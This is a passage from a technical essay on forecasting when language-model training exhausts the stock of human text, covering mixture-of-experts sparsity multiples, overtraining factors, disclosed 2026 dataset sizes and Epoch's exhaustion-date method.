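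None of these results supports using 20 tokens per *total* parameter, although DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 22 is close to that. If activating one expert in 32 raises the best ratio per active parameter sixfold, the best ratio per total parameter falls, because total parameters grow much faster than tokens. With DeepSeek-V3's ratio of active to total parameters, it would be about 7 tokens per total parameter.

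### Ratios far outside the experiments

The scaling laws are least reliable at the ratios developers now use, such as DeepSeek-V3's ratio of about 400 tokens per active parameter. The highest ratio in the runs by Ludziejewski and colleagues was a little over 70. They declined to apply their equation to an example 16-expert model that would need a ratio of 414, because that was beyond their data.

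Kricheli and colleagues' finding about fits made at too few ratios also applies here. Forecasters find the best ratio by following a fixed-compute curve, which passes through ratios that such a study never tested. None of the four laws they analyse has a term for experts, so this is a general warning and not a test of the studies above. They also found that when all the runs share one ratio, a term linking model size with data adds another poorly determined direction to the fit.

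The Amazon equation has a related problem. Sarkar and colleagues report that their data determine only two of its 11 constants individually. The other nine can shift together without changing the fit much. One of them is the exponent for total parameters, which largely sets how the best ratio changes with sparsity. The equation predicts losses well, including for the largest models they held out of the fit, but the multiple of 8 is much less certain than those predictions.

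### The argument for earlier exhaustion

Nesov argues that sparse models will use up natural text sooner than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. He multiplies the ratio of about 40 that Meta found for Llama 3 by 6, which gives 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, the run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP he expects from a 2026 system would need 400 trillion tokens, more than the effective stock of about 300 trillion. At Chinchilla's ratio, the same run would need only 115 trillion. He calculates that a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens at the ratio of 240.

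Sparsity makes text run out sooner because, with a higher ratio, a run needs the same amount of text at lower compute. If the ratio is m times higher and compute grows g-fold a year, demand reaches the same level ln(m) / ln(g) years earlier. If compute grows 4x a year, a ratio 3 times higher makes the date about nine and a half months earlier, and a ratio 6 times higher makes it about 15 months earlier.

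The argument assumes that multiples measured at or below 10²¹ FLOP still hold at millions of times more compute. The multiples decline in two of the three studies, which is a good reason to doubt that. The argument also combines a dense ratio measured on Meta's text with a sparsity multiple measured on Apple's, though both depend on the text used.

The models would also have to be very large. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 240 tokens per active parameter implies about 6 trillion active parameters. With DeepSeek-V3's ratio of total to active parameters, the model would have more than 100 trillion total parameters, about 150 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Nesov himself has doubted whether models of that size are workable.

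Storing and connecting many experts slows training. Abnar and colleagues found that more sparsity always helped, but they did not account for memory or communication between chips. Sarkar and colleagues accounted for both and estimated that, on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, the sparsest design they compared took 1.7 times as long per operation as the densest. If a forecaster calculated compute from chip-hours and assumed a dense model's efficiency, that slowdown would make the actual compute 41% lower than calculated and the compute-optimal tokens about 23% lower.

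For a smaller cluster of 32 chips running for five days, they found that models above 96% sparsity couldn't complete the planned amount of compute. The model with the lowest predicted loss was less sparse than the optimum calculated from compute alone. Hardware may therefore limit how far developers push sparsity, but 96% is above DeepSeek-V3's 94%, measured by parameters.

A developer with a limit on total parameters, for example because the model must fit on certain chips, can use a mixture of experts to process more tokens with the same compute. As a rule of thumb for up to eight experts, Ludziejewski and colleagues suggest that a mixture-of-experts model will outperform a compute-optimal dense model with the same total parameters if it trains on the dense model's token count multiplied by its number of experts. In their example, a four-expert model with 1.1 billion total parameters trained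 on 32 billion tokens would outperform a dense model of the same size trained on 8 billion. Memory limits can therefore raise token demand even where the compute-optimal multiple is small.

### Changing the ratio before adding overtraining

A forecaster should first multiply the dense ratio by a sparsity multiple m, and only then apply an overtraining factor k:

D = √(k × m × 20 × C / 6)

The value of k must come from a comparison with the adjusted ratio, m × 20. For DeepSeek-V3, the choice of m changes k a great deal:

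| Sparsity multiple (m) | Best tokens per active parameter | Compute-optimal tokens | Overtraining factor (k) left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.4 trillion | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 5.8 trillion | 6.6 |
| 6 | 120 | 8.2 trillion | 3.3 |
| 8 | 160 | 9.5 trillion | 2.5 |

In every row, DeepSeek still used more text than was compute-optimal. Starting from Meta's ratio of about 40 instead of 20 would halve k, leaving little overtraining at the highest multiple.

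If the forecaster takes k = 20 from the first row and also multiplies the ratio by 6 for sparsity, the formula gives 37 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, almost 2.5 times the true figure.

A multiple of 3 is a reasonable central value for very sparse models, with a range from 1 to 8. The low end allows for the decline at higher compute in two of the studies, and the high end comes from the Amazon equation. At 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, before any overtraining, that range gives 410 to 1,150 trillion tokens, with about 710 trillion at a multiple of 3.

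## Choosing an overtraining factor

Developers overtrain because Chinchilla's ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run a model after training. Each token a model processes or generates takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with half as many active parameters needs half as much compute per token. With enough use, that saving exceeds the extra training compute a smaller model needs to match a larger one's quality.

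Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, give the example of a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens for users. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on enough text to match it would cut the total compute for training and use by 17%.

### What the factor multiplies

The overtraining factor k compares a model's tokens-per-parameter ratio with the compute-optimal ratio r:

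k = (D / N) / r

N counts active parameters, and r includes any sparsity multiple. At fixed compute, tokens rise by a factor of √k and parameters fall by the same factor.

| k | Tokens at fixed compute | Parameters | Compute an optimal run would need for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4x | 0.71x | 96% |
| 5 | 2.2x | 0.45x | 80% |
| 10 | 3.2x | 0.32x | 63% |
| 100 | 10x | 0.10x | 18% |

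The last column uses the refitted Chinchilla exponents to show how much overtraining reduces training efficiency. A factor of 2 barely reduces it. At a factor of 100, a compute-optimal model could match the overtrained one with less than a fifth of the compute.

*InfoLaw* (2026), a paper on scaling laws for mixed and repeated data, defines the degree of overtraining the same way but uses a different formula for the optimal number of tokens. For Llama 3-70B, that formula gives an overtraining factor of about 21, compared with about 11 when r is 20. Forecasters should therefore state the ratio they measured k against.

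At the same compute, overtraining by a factor of k = 5 takes 2.2 times the tokens. Treating k as the token multiplier is a common mistake. If the developer keeps the model the same size, tokens do rise fivefold, but so does compute.

The other common mistake is to use the raw ratio of tokens to parameters as k. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) states in an appendix that Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, "∼290× the recommended ratio". But 2 trillion divided by 7 billion is about 290 tokens per parameter, which is about 14 times the recommended 20. The paper makes the same mistake for two Google models, Gemma-7B (857x, which should be 43x) and Gemma 2-9B (889x, which should be 44x). A forecaster who used 290 as k, rather than 14, would multiply tokens by 17 instead of 3.8.

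### How much use pays for overtraining

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute, including the tokens I that the model processes for users over its lifetime:

minimise 6 × N × D + 2 × N × I

They found the best N and D numerically because there is no closed-form solution. The best k, however, depends only on how inference compute compares with training compute. Call that ratio ρ, which equals I / 3D. Minimising the total at a fixed loss requires

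α × A / N^α = (1 + ρ) × β × B / D^β

With no inference, ρ is zero and this is the compute-optimal condition. Rearranging it gives

k = (1 + ρ)^(2 / (α + β))

With the refitted exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, the power is 2.8. If serving users will take as much compute as training did, the best overtraining factor k is about 7. A factor of 5 is best when inference compute is about 0.8 times training compute, a factor of 10 at 1.3 times, and a factor of 100 at about 4 times.

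Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. If a single model trained on 13 trillion tokens (the unconfirmed count for GPT-4) generated all of them, inference would use about 1.2 times as much compute as training, and the best k would be about 9. OpenAI spread that text over several models, but the 46 trillion excludes the tokens users typed in. Reinforcement learning also favours smaller models, because the model must generate many attempts at each problem.

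The formula also works in dollars if ρ is inference spending divided by training spending. The best k is then usually higher, because models write their output one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips achieve 50% of their peak speed in training and only 1% when writing output. Serving 2 trillion tokens with a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.3% more compute than the best alternative of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

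They also calculated that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects 1.5 billion requests should train a 16-billion-parameter model on 3.35 trillion tokens. That is 209 tokens per parameter, so k is about 10 relative to Chinchilla's ratio of 20. But they used the original Chinchilla constants, which give a compute-optimal ratio near 60 at Gopher's compute. Relative to that ratio, k is between 3 and 4.

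To test whether small models keep improving at such ratios, they trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss kept falling throughout, which counts against an earlier claim that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can't catch up however much text it gets. Only the 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter. The larger ones stopped at 1,000 or fewer.

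But the gains were smaller than scaling laws predict. Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla equation to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then added runs with higher ratios. As they added these runs, the fitted curves became flatter, and the estimated loss that no amount of training can remove rose from 0.17 to 1.45. A law fitted at ordinary ratios therefore overestimates the benefit of extra text, and the values of k calculated above are probably too high, especially the largest.

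### Epoch's profit model

Sardana and colleagues assumed that demand for a model doesn't depend on its price. Villalobos and colleagues made demand depend on both price and quality. In their model, a developer chooses N, D and a price P per token, measured in units of compute cost, to maximise profit:

I × (P − 2N) − 6 × N × D

The total compute for training and inference is fixed at C₀ = 6ND + 2NI. Demand follows

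I = I₀ × L^(−r) × P^(−h)

Here L is the part of the loss that more training can remove, and I₀ sets the size of the market. The parameter r (not the ratio above) measures how strongly customers respond to quality, and h measures how strongly they respond to price. At h = 1, customers spend the same amount whatever the price, and if h is above 1, they spend more when the price falls. Villalobos and colleagues argue that h should exceed 1, as for most goods, and that r should be at least about 7, because otherwise profit wouldn't rise with training compute.

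They solved the model for three pairs of values:

| r | h | Overtraining they report |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | very close to compute-optimal |
| 7 | 2 | about 5x |
| 10 | 2.4 | rises with compute, about 100x at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The price response h matters so much because a smaller model can serve more tokens on the same budget. If customers spend little more when prices fall, the extra tokens bring in little revenue, so the developer optimizes almost entirely for quality.

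The printed equations don't quite lead to these results. Total compute is fixed, so maximising profit means maximising revenue, and the developer's problem reduces to maximising

(h − 1) × ln I − r × ln L

With the refitted exponents, the best k is about 1.3 for the pair in the table's top row and about 11 for the other two. It doesn't rise with compute, because every part of the model is a power law. Villalobos and colleagues may have used assumptions not listed in the appendix, but the equations alone don't adequately support the 100x policy.

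The optimum is also very flat. With r = 7 and h = 2, a developer who chose a factor of 5 or 30 instead of 11 would lose only about 4% of revenue. Even a developer who knew its customers' behaviour exactly would have little reason to prefer one factor in that range over another, although the number of tokens varies by a factor of 2.4 across it. The model explains why developers overtrain, but a forecaster can't use it to predict by how much. Villalobos and colleagues chose 5x as a reasonable value and described the degree of overtraining as hard to predict.

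### Models that try a problem many times

A model can also attempt a problem many times, which helps if a checker can identify a correct answer. Smaller models can make more attempts for the same compute. Roberts and colleagues extended the Chinchilla loss equation to include n, the number of attempts:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / n^γ

Each attempt takes about 2N operations per token, so an inference budget of C_inf per token allows n = C_inf / (2N) attempts. This equation was fitted to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, and a separate model was fitted for the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. Both fits gave optimal ratios far above 20 tokens per parameter.

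They tested this by comparing models trained with the same compute, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and giving each the same inference budget. On questions that required simple reasoning, the best overtrained model, with 37 million parameters, succeeded on 57.9%, compared with 18.4% for the 901-million-parameter model chosen by the Chinchilla approach. The small model could make 27 attempts for each attempt by the larger one. By the compute formula, the small model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, so k is about 156.

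Overtrained models scored higher than the Chinchilla choice on all eight tasks, but the scores were often very low. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the best overtrained model scored 0.14% and the Chinchilla choice 0.07%. In five of the eight comparisons, the Chinchilla choice also had only about 5 tokens per parameter, well below 20.

If this result held for large models, training tokens would grow faster than the square root of compute. With a fixed inference budget, a larger model gets fewer attempts, so beyond some size adding parameters makes results worse overall. A developer with more training compute would then use nearly all of the extra compute for training on more tokens. In practice, developers also raise their inference budgets, which lets the best size grow. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the method needs answers that can be checked, so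 I wouldn't use these factors to forecast the largest training runs.

Developers also fine-tune their models after pretraining, and overtraining makes this harder. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found this problem, which it calls catastrophic overtraining, in models of several sizes and designs. Its theoretical analysis predicts that the damage is worst when the fine-tuning task differs greatly from the pretraining text. The paper does not establish which pretraining choices cause the worst cases.

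After Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three sets of questions, the overtrained models still scored higher, but the recommended ratios were somewhat lower. On science questions from the SciQ set, for example, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% after one kind of fine-tuning, and the Chinchilla choice scored 57.6%. Before fine-tuning, the scores were 1.2% and 0.22%. The harm to fine-tuning is therefore a reason to choose a lower k, but not a reason to assume that developers won't overtrain.

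### Ratios in released models

A forecaster can also measure how far developers have gone. Because C = 6 × N × D, the tokens-per-parameter ratio equals 6D² / C, which doesn't require the number of parameters. For six models in Epoch AI's table, this gives:

| Model | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | 6D² / C | k against 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.37 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 20 | 1.0 |
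| Llama 3-70B | 15 trillion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 171 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 40 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 104 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,620 | 81 |

The formula squares the dataset size, so entering words instead of tokens would lower the ratio by more than a third. Errors in compute have a smaller but still visible effect. For Llama 3-70B, dividing 15 trillion tokens by 70 billion parameters gives a ratio of 214 and a k of 11. The formula gives lower values because Epoch's compute figure for that model is higher than 6 × N × D.

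Behemoth and Qwen3 are mixture-of-experts models, so part of their apparent overtraining comes from a higher optimal ratio. With a sparsity multiple of 3, Behemoth's k falls to 1.7 and Qwen3's to 27.

Several developers disclosed token counts for mixture-of-experts models in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from DeepSeek, while *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) each describe one from Nvidia. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) covers three models from the American company Arcee AI, but the table omits the smallest. Compute here equals 6 × active parameters × tokens.

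| Model | Tokens | Active parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter | k against 20 | k against 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 670 | 34 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2,460 | 123 | 41 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | 55 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 18 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 25 trillion | 12 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,080 | 104 | 35 |
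| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 13 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,310 | 65 | 22 |
| Trinity Mini | 10 trillion | 3 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 3,330 | 167 | 56 |

Even with the sparsity multiple of 3 in the last column, every model in this table is overtrained at least sixfold.

These counts include all tokens, not only human text. Nvidia's corpus for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes web text, questions and answers written by models. Its largest component, which combines filtered and synthetic web text, made up about 49% of the 15 trillion tokens in the main part of training, out of 20 trillion in total. A k measured from such a model therefore overstates its demand for human text.

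### Whether the largest models are overtrained less

Villalobos and colleagues argue that heavy overtraining is mostly limited to small models because it costs too much near the frontier. Their example is Llama 3, whose 8-billion-parameter version is overtrained by almost 100x and whose 70-billion-parameter version by only about 10x. They add that a compute-optimal model is the most capable one a developer can train on a given budget, which matters most to developers trying to build the best model.

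*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also shows heavy overtraining in the 8-billion version, at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Meta's 405-billion version, at 39 tokens per parameter, has a k of only 2. Other developers' small models are heavily overtrained too. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, about 850 per parameter, for a k of 42.

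The 2026 models follow the same pattern. DeepSeek trained Pro and Flash on almost the same amount of text, so Pro, the larger model, has about a quarter of Flash's ratio. Nvidia trained Ultra on less text than Super, though Ultra has more than four times as many active parameters. Arcee used 10 trillion tokens for both Trinity Mini and the even smaller Trinity Nano. Nano has a billion active parameters, which gives it a k of 500 relative to a baseline of 20 tokens per active parameter.

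But this pattern doesn't show that developers chose a lower k for their largest models because of cost. They may have assembled one large dataset and used most of it for every model in the family, so k falls automatically as models grow. A limited supply of good text would have the same effect. If cost determines k, it could rise at the frontier as inference spending grows, but if the dataset determines it, k will keep falling until developers find more text.

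The disclosed models also used far less compute than frontier models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a fifth of the compute Epoch lists for Behemoth, which used about a tenth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. With k measured relative to Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, if all of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to pretraining, a k of 1 would require 41 trillion tokens and a k of 5 would require 91 trillion. Both exceed the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3, the largest dataset a developer has clearly disclosed. If half the compute went to reinforcement learning, the figures would be 29 trillion and 65 trillion.

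Behemoth is therefore the best guide to a leading run, since it used the most compute of any model whose developer disclosed how much text it was trained on. Its factor of 5.2 is close to the 5x that Villalobos and colleagues chose. Both are measured against 20 tokens per parameter, so they already include any effect of sparsity, and applying a separate sparsity multiple would count that effect twice.

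A reasonable range for the combined factor is from 2 (Llama 3.1-405B) to 34 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). A factor of 34 gives about four times as many tokens as a factor of 2. I think the lower half of the range is more likely for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP or more, because a factor of 34 at that scale would need more than 1,000 trillion tokens.

### How overtraining moves the exhaustion date

To find the compute at which a run needs a stock of S tokens, set D equal to S in the compute formula:

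C = 6 × S² / (20 × k)

Overtraining by a factor of k therefore divides the compute needed to use up the stock by k, not by √k. If compute grows g-fold a year, the stock runs out ln(k) / ln(g) years earlier, as it does with a sparsity multiple.

| Growth in compute | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 4x a year | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
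| 3x a year | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.4x a year | 4.8 years | 6.8 years | 13.7 years |

Villalobos and colleagues moved their date from 2028 to 2027 for 5x overtraining and to 2025 for 100x. These shifts of one and three years match what the formula gives if compute grows 4x to 5x a year. Overtraining matters much more if growth slows, because each year then adds less compute. At the 1.4x a year Nesov expects after 2028, 5x overtraining would shift the date by almost five years.

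They also say that the 5x case would exhaust the stock at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but dividing their compute-optimal figure of 5 × 10²⁸ by 5 gives 10²⁸. They probably used two stock sizes. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is compute-optimal with about 400 trillion tokens, the size they give for the stock at exhaustion. With the 300 trillion they estimate for 2024, the 5x case needs 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to their 6 × 10²⁷. The difference between the two results equals about five months of compute growth at 4x a year.

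Their dates for overtraining also don't follow from the medians of their compute projection. If the largest run grows at the rate implied by the 2025 and 2030 medians, it reaches 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about the first half of 2028, not 2027. The 2028 baseline includes the historical extrapolation in its average, while the chart of overtraining policies uses only the compute projection and covers 2025 to 2030.

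Actual compute has grown faster than those medians, which brings the 5x date back to 2027. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025 and growing 4x a year, the largest run would reach 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about April 2027 and 10²⁸ in about September. This assumes that all of the compute goes to pretraining. If only half does, both dates are about six months later, in late 2027 and early 2028.

The 100x overtraining factor has already proved too high. At that factor, a pretraining run with Grok 4's compute would have needed about 410 trillion tokens in 2025, more than the whole effective stock. No developer has disclosed a dataset close to that size. If xAI had trained Grok 4 on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Qwen3 used, the model's k relative to 20 tokens per parameter would be only about 0.8.

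## Finding the date when demand meets the stock of text

With a growth rate from either method, a forecaster needs only a starting dataset size and an estimate of the stock of text to calculate an exhaustion date. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the effective stock, which excludes poor text and includes the gain from repetition, was about 300 trillion tokens in 2024 (90% interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expect it to be about 400 trillion by the time demand catches up.

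The date follows from one formula:

date = start year + log(S / D₀) / log(g)

S is the stock, D₀ the size of the largest training set in the start year, and g the factor by which that size grows each year. With a stock of 400 trillion tokens, the two methods give:

| Method | Starting size (2024) | Growth a year | S / D₀ | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical extrapolation | 10 trillion | 2.4x | 40 | 4.2 | early 2028 |
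| Compute-based projection | 13 trillion | 2.1x | 31 | 4.6 | mid-2028 |

The 13 trillion is the compute-optimal number of tokens for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2.1x is the square root of 4.5x, which is the middle of the measured range for compute growth. Both rows count from January 2024. Counting from mid-2024 makes both dates half a year later.

The stock also grows, so the formula needs a small correction if S is the 2024 stock. If S grows by a fraction h a year, demand catches up more slowly, and the divisor becomes log(g) − log(1 + h). Villalobos and colleagues put h between 0% and 10%. Under the historical method, a stock of 300 trillion tokens lasts until late 2027 at 0% growth and mid-2028 at 10%. Their figure of 400 trillion tokens when demand meets the stock corresponds to growth of about 7.5% a year.

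The date depends much more on how fast demand grows. The 95% interval for the historical rate is 0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, which puts the date for 400 trillion tokens between May 2027 and the end of 2029. Under the compute-based method, compute growth of 4x to 5x a year gives a narrower range, from early to late 2028.

### Combining the methods into one forecast

Villalobos and colleagues turned these uncertain inputs into an interval by giving each one a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. An estimate is then as likely to be too high by a factor of two as too low by the same factor. This suits a quantity like the stock of text, whose interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The middle of that interval on a log scale is about 316 trillion, close to their central estimate.

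They worked out the resulting uncertainty by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. A forecaster can run the whole calculation like this:

1. Draw a stock of text and its growth rate.
2. Pick one of the two methods at random, with a 50% chance of each.
3. For the historical method, draw a starting size and a growth rate. For the compute-based method, draw a path of future compute and convert it into tokens.
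4. Record the first year in which the training set is as large as the stock.

After thousands of repeats, the median recorded year is the central forecast, and the 10th and 90th percentiles bound an 80% interval.

The random choice in step 2 corresponds to the equation in the paper, which averages the two cumulative distributions:

F(x) = ½ × (F_H(x) + F_C(x))

F_H(x) is the probability, under the historical method, that the largest training set in a given year has at most x tokens. F_C(x) is the same probability under the compute-based method. If the historical method gave an 80% chance that a training set would exceed the stock by some year, and the compute-based method gave 40%, the mixture would give 60%.

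Averaging the two token forecasts would produce a path between them with a narrower spread. The mixture assumes that one method is right but leaves open which one, so it keeps the extreme outcomes of both.

The median projected date is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, still repeats the median as the year in which the stock is expected to be fully used.

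Either method can give the early end of the interval. If the stock is only 100 trillion tokens, the historical method gives mid-2026 at its central growth rate. The late end comes mainly from the compute-based method. The historical method gives mid-2031 even with a fixed stock of 1,000 trillion tokens and growth of 0.27 OOM a year. The compute-based method can give much later dates because the 2022 compute projection is so uncertain. At 20 tokens per parameter, the projection's 2030 interval converts to between about 40 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, and a developer on the lowest path wouldn't reach the stock until long after 2032.

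### Whether the methods deserve equal weight

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch give the historical projection half the weight in their mixture, but say in a footnote that it "seems to contradict reasonable assumptions about compute scaling". They still think a mixture represents their uncertainty well. If the historical projection does contradict reasonable assumptions, it is odd to give it as much weight as the other method.

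The trends in tokens and compute contradict each other if developers stay at 20 tokens per parameter. Token growth of 2.4x a year would then require compute to grow 5.8x a year, faster than the measured 4x to 5x. By 2030 the historical token trend reaches 1,900 trillion tokens, which would take about 1.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP to train on. That is more than five times the compute that Epoch AI considered feasible for a training run that year.

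But developers train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. With an overtraining factor of about 5, roughly what Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could process all 1,900 trillion tokens. In early 2028, when the projections reach the stock of text, a factor of 1.7 would be enough. A compute-optimal run on the number of tokens projected from the historical trend would then take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and compute growing 4.5x a year would provide about 3 × 10²⁸.

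Equal weights are therefore defensible for dates up to about 2028. They are harder to defend after that, because the historical line is possible only with more overtraining every year. A better mixture would give the historical method less weight in later years. With Epoch's 2022 compute projection, that would move the late end of the interval beyond 2032.

Changing the mixture weights would do little to the median date, because the median of a mixture always lies between the medians of its parts. With compute growing 4.5x a year, those medians span only about four months, from early to mid-2028. The range is wider with the compute projection that Epoch used, in which growth slows over time and the medians reach 400 trillion tokens only around 2030.

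Weighting the two methods also can't correct an error they share. For October 2026, the historical line gives about 110 trillion tokens and the compute-based line about 100 trillion. The largest clearly disclosed training set is still Qwen3's, at 36 trillion. Developers that publish nothing may have trained on much more. But if 36 trillion were the record in October 2026, restarting the historical formula from there would put the date when demand meets the stock in mid-2029, more than a year later than the original calculation.

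### How a larger stock changes the date

If the stock is f times larger than the forecaster assumed, the date moves by log(f) / log(g) years, where g is the annual growth factor of token demand, whatever the original size of the stock. Under the historical method, ten times more text delays the date by 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6 years. Under the compute-based method, training on ten times more tokens takes 100 times more compute, so the delay is about 3.1 years if compute grows 4.5x a year.

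| Effective stock (tokens) | Historical extrapolation | Compute-based projection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | mid-2026 | late 2026 |
| 300 trillion | late 2027 | early 2028 |
| 400 trillion | early 2028 | mid-2028 |
| 1,000 trillion | early 2029 | late 2029 |
| 3,000 trillion | mid-2030 | early 2031 |

The 90% interval for the stock spans a factor of ten, but the date when demand reaches it varies by only about three years across that range. An error of a factor of two in the stock moves the date by nine to eleven months. The effect is this small only while demand keeps growing fast. If compute growth fell to the 1.4x a year that Nesov expects after 2028, demand would take almost 14 years to grow tenfold.

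Private text is the largest addition that Villalobos and colleagues considered. They estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding these to a high estimate for the indexed web gives about 3 quadrillion, which they estimate would delay the date by about a year and a half. If the stock triples, the formula gives a similar delay of 1.3 years under the historical method and 1.5 under the compute-based method. They expect social media text to be worse than web pages and doubt that any one developer could obtain all of it, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

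Paying people to write would help even less. The same paper calculates that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is about 88 trillion tokens. If repeating each token tripled its value to developers, a year of this work would add roughly 260 trillion tokens to an effective stock of 400 trillion and delay the date by seven or eight months.

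### Counting repeated text only once

Demand and stock have to be measured on the same basis. The effective stock already includes the gain from repeating text in training, so also reducing demand to account for repetition would count that gain twice.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of raw text, and that developers can use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much harm to the model. The middle of that range on a log scale, 20%, leaves about 100 trillion distinct usable tokens. Training on the same text repeatedly multiplies this by 2 to 5, and a multiplier of about 3 gives the effective stock of 300 trillion.

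Villalobos and colleagues based the multiplier on experiments in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which measured how much fresh text would have produced a model as good as one trained on repeated text. The experiments suggested a maximum gain of 3x to 15x, but Villalobos and colleagues capped it at 5x because reaching 15x would take an impractical number of passes over the same text. Developers typically make one to four passes.

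There are two consistent ways to compare demand with supply:

- Compare all the tokens the model processes, including repeats, with the effective stock of 300 trillion.
- Divide the tokens processed by 3 to get distinct tokens, and compare them with the distinct stock of 100 trillion.

Both give the same date. Dividing demand by 3 and then comparing it with the effective stock gives a date 1.3 years too late under the historical method and 1.5 years too late under the compute-based method.

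Even the first comparison is only approximate. A model learns less from repeated text than from fresh text, so a developer has to process more than 300 trillion tokens to get the full value of an effective stock of 300 trillion. The dates are therefore slightly too early for a developer that relies heavily on repetition.

The historical method has a more serious problem. Villalobos and colleagues define dataset size without repeats, so the historical line projects distinct tokens and should be compared with the stock of distinct text. Growing from 10 trillion tokens at 2.4x a year, it would reach that stock of 100 trillion in mid-2026, about 15 months before it reaches the effective stock in late 2027. The later date is right only if the recorded sizes count all tokens processed, including repeats. That is probably true of the most influential entries, since developers usually announce how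 many tokens they trained a model on. The record would then mix the two kinds of count, and the error grows as developers repeat more text.

Some developers disclose both the size of their dataset and the number of tokens used in training. NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-nano-30b-a3b* (2025), which describes a small mixture-of-experts model, lists a dataset of 10.65 trillion tokens but about 25 trillion tokens of training, so each token was used 2.3 times on average. According to the *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) technical report, the company first trained the model on 23.5 trillion tokens of varied text and then on 1.5 trillion tokens of high-quality text. For the larger Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA lists a dataset of about 15.1 trillion tokens and again about 25 trillion tokens of training, or 1.7 uses per token. With growth of 2.4x a year, starting the projection from 25 trillion tokens instead of 10.65 trillion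 would move the projected date by almost a year.

The word "effective" can also mislead. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists each source's raw tokens, number of epochs and resulting "effective" tokens. The paper's effective count includes every repeat in full, whereas Epoch's effective stock counts repeats only by the gain they bring. For a forecast, the raw column measures distinct text and the effective column measures tokens processed.

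### Subtracting synthetic text

Epoch leaves text written by models out of the stock, so forecasters have to treat it differently from repeated text. They can subtract the synthetic part of a training set from demand without double counting, as long as that part doesn't simply restate human text.

The few developers that disclose the synthetic share of their training data in 2026 report a large one. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained four of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion (45%) were synthetic. Nearly 17% of the corpus consists of worked solutions with the reasoning written out. The team didn't verify most of the synthetic text, arguing that one wrong token in a document leaves the tokens around it useful for training.

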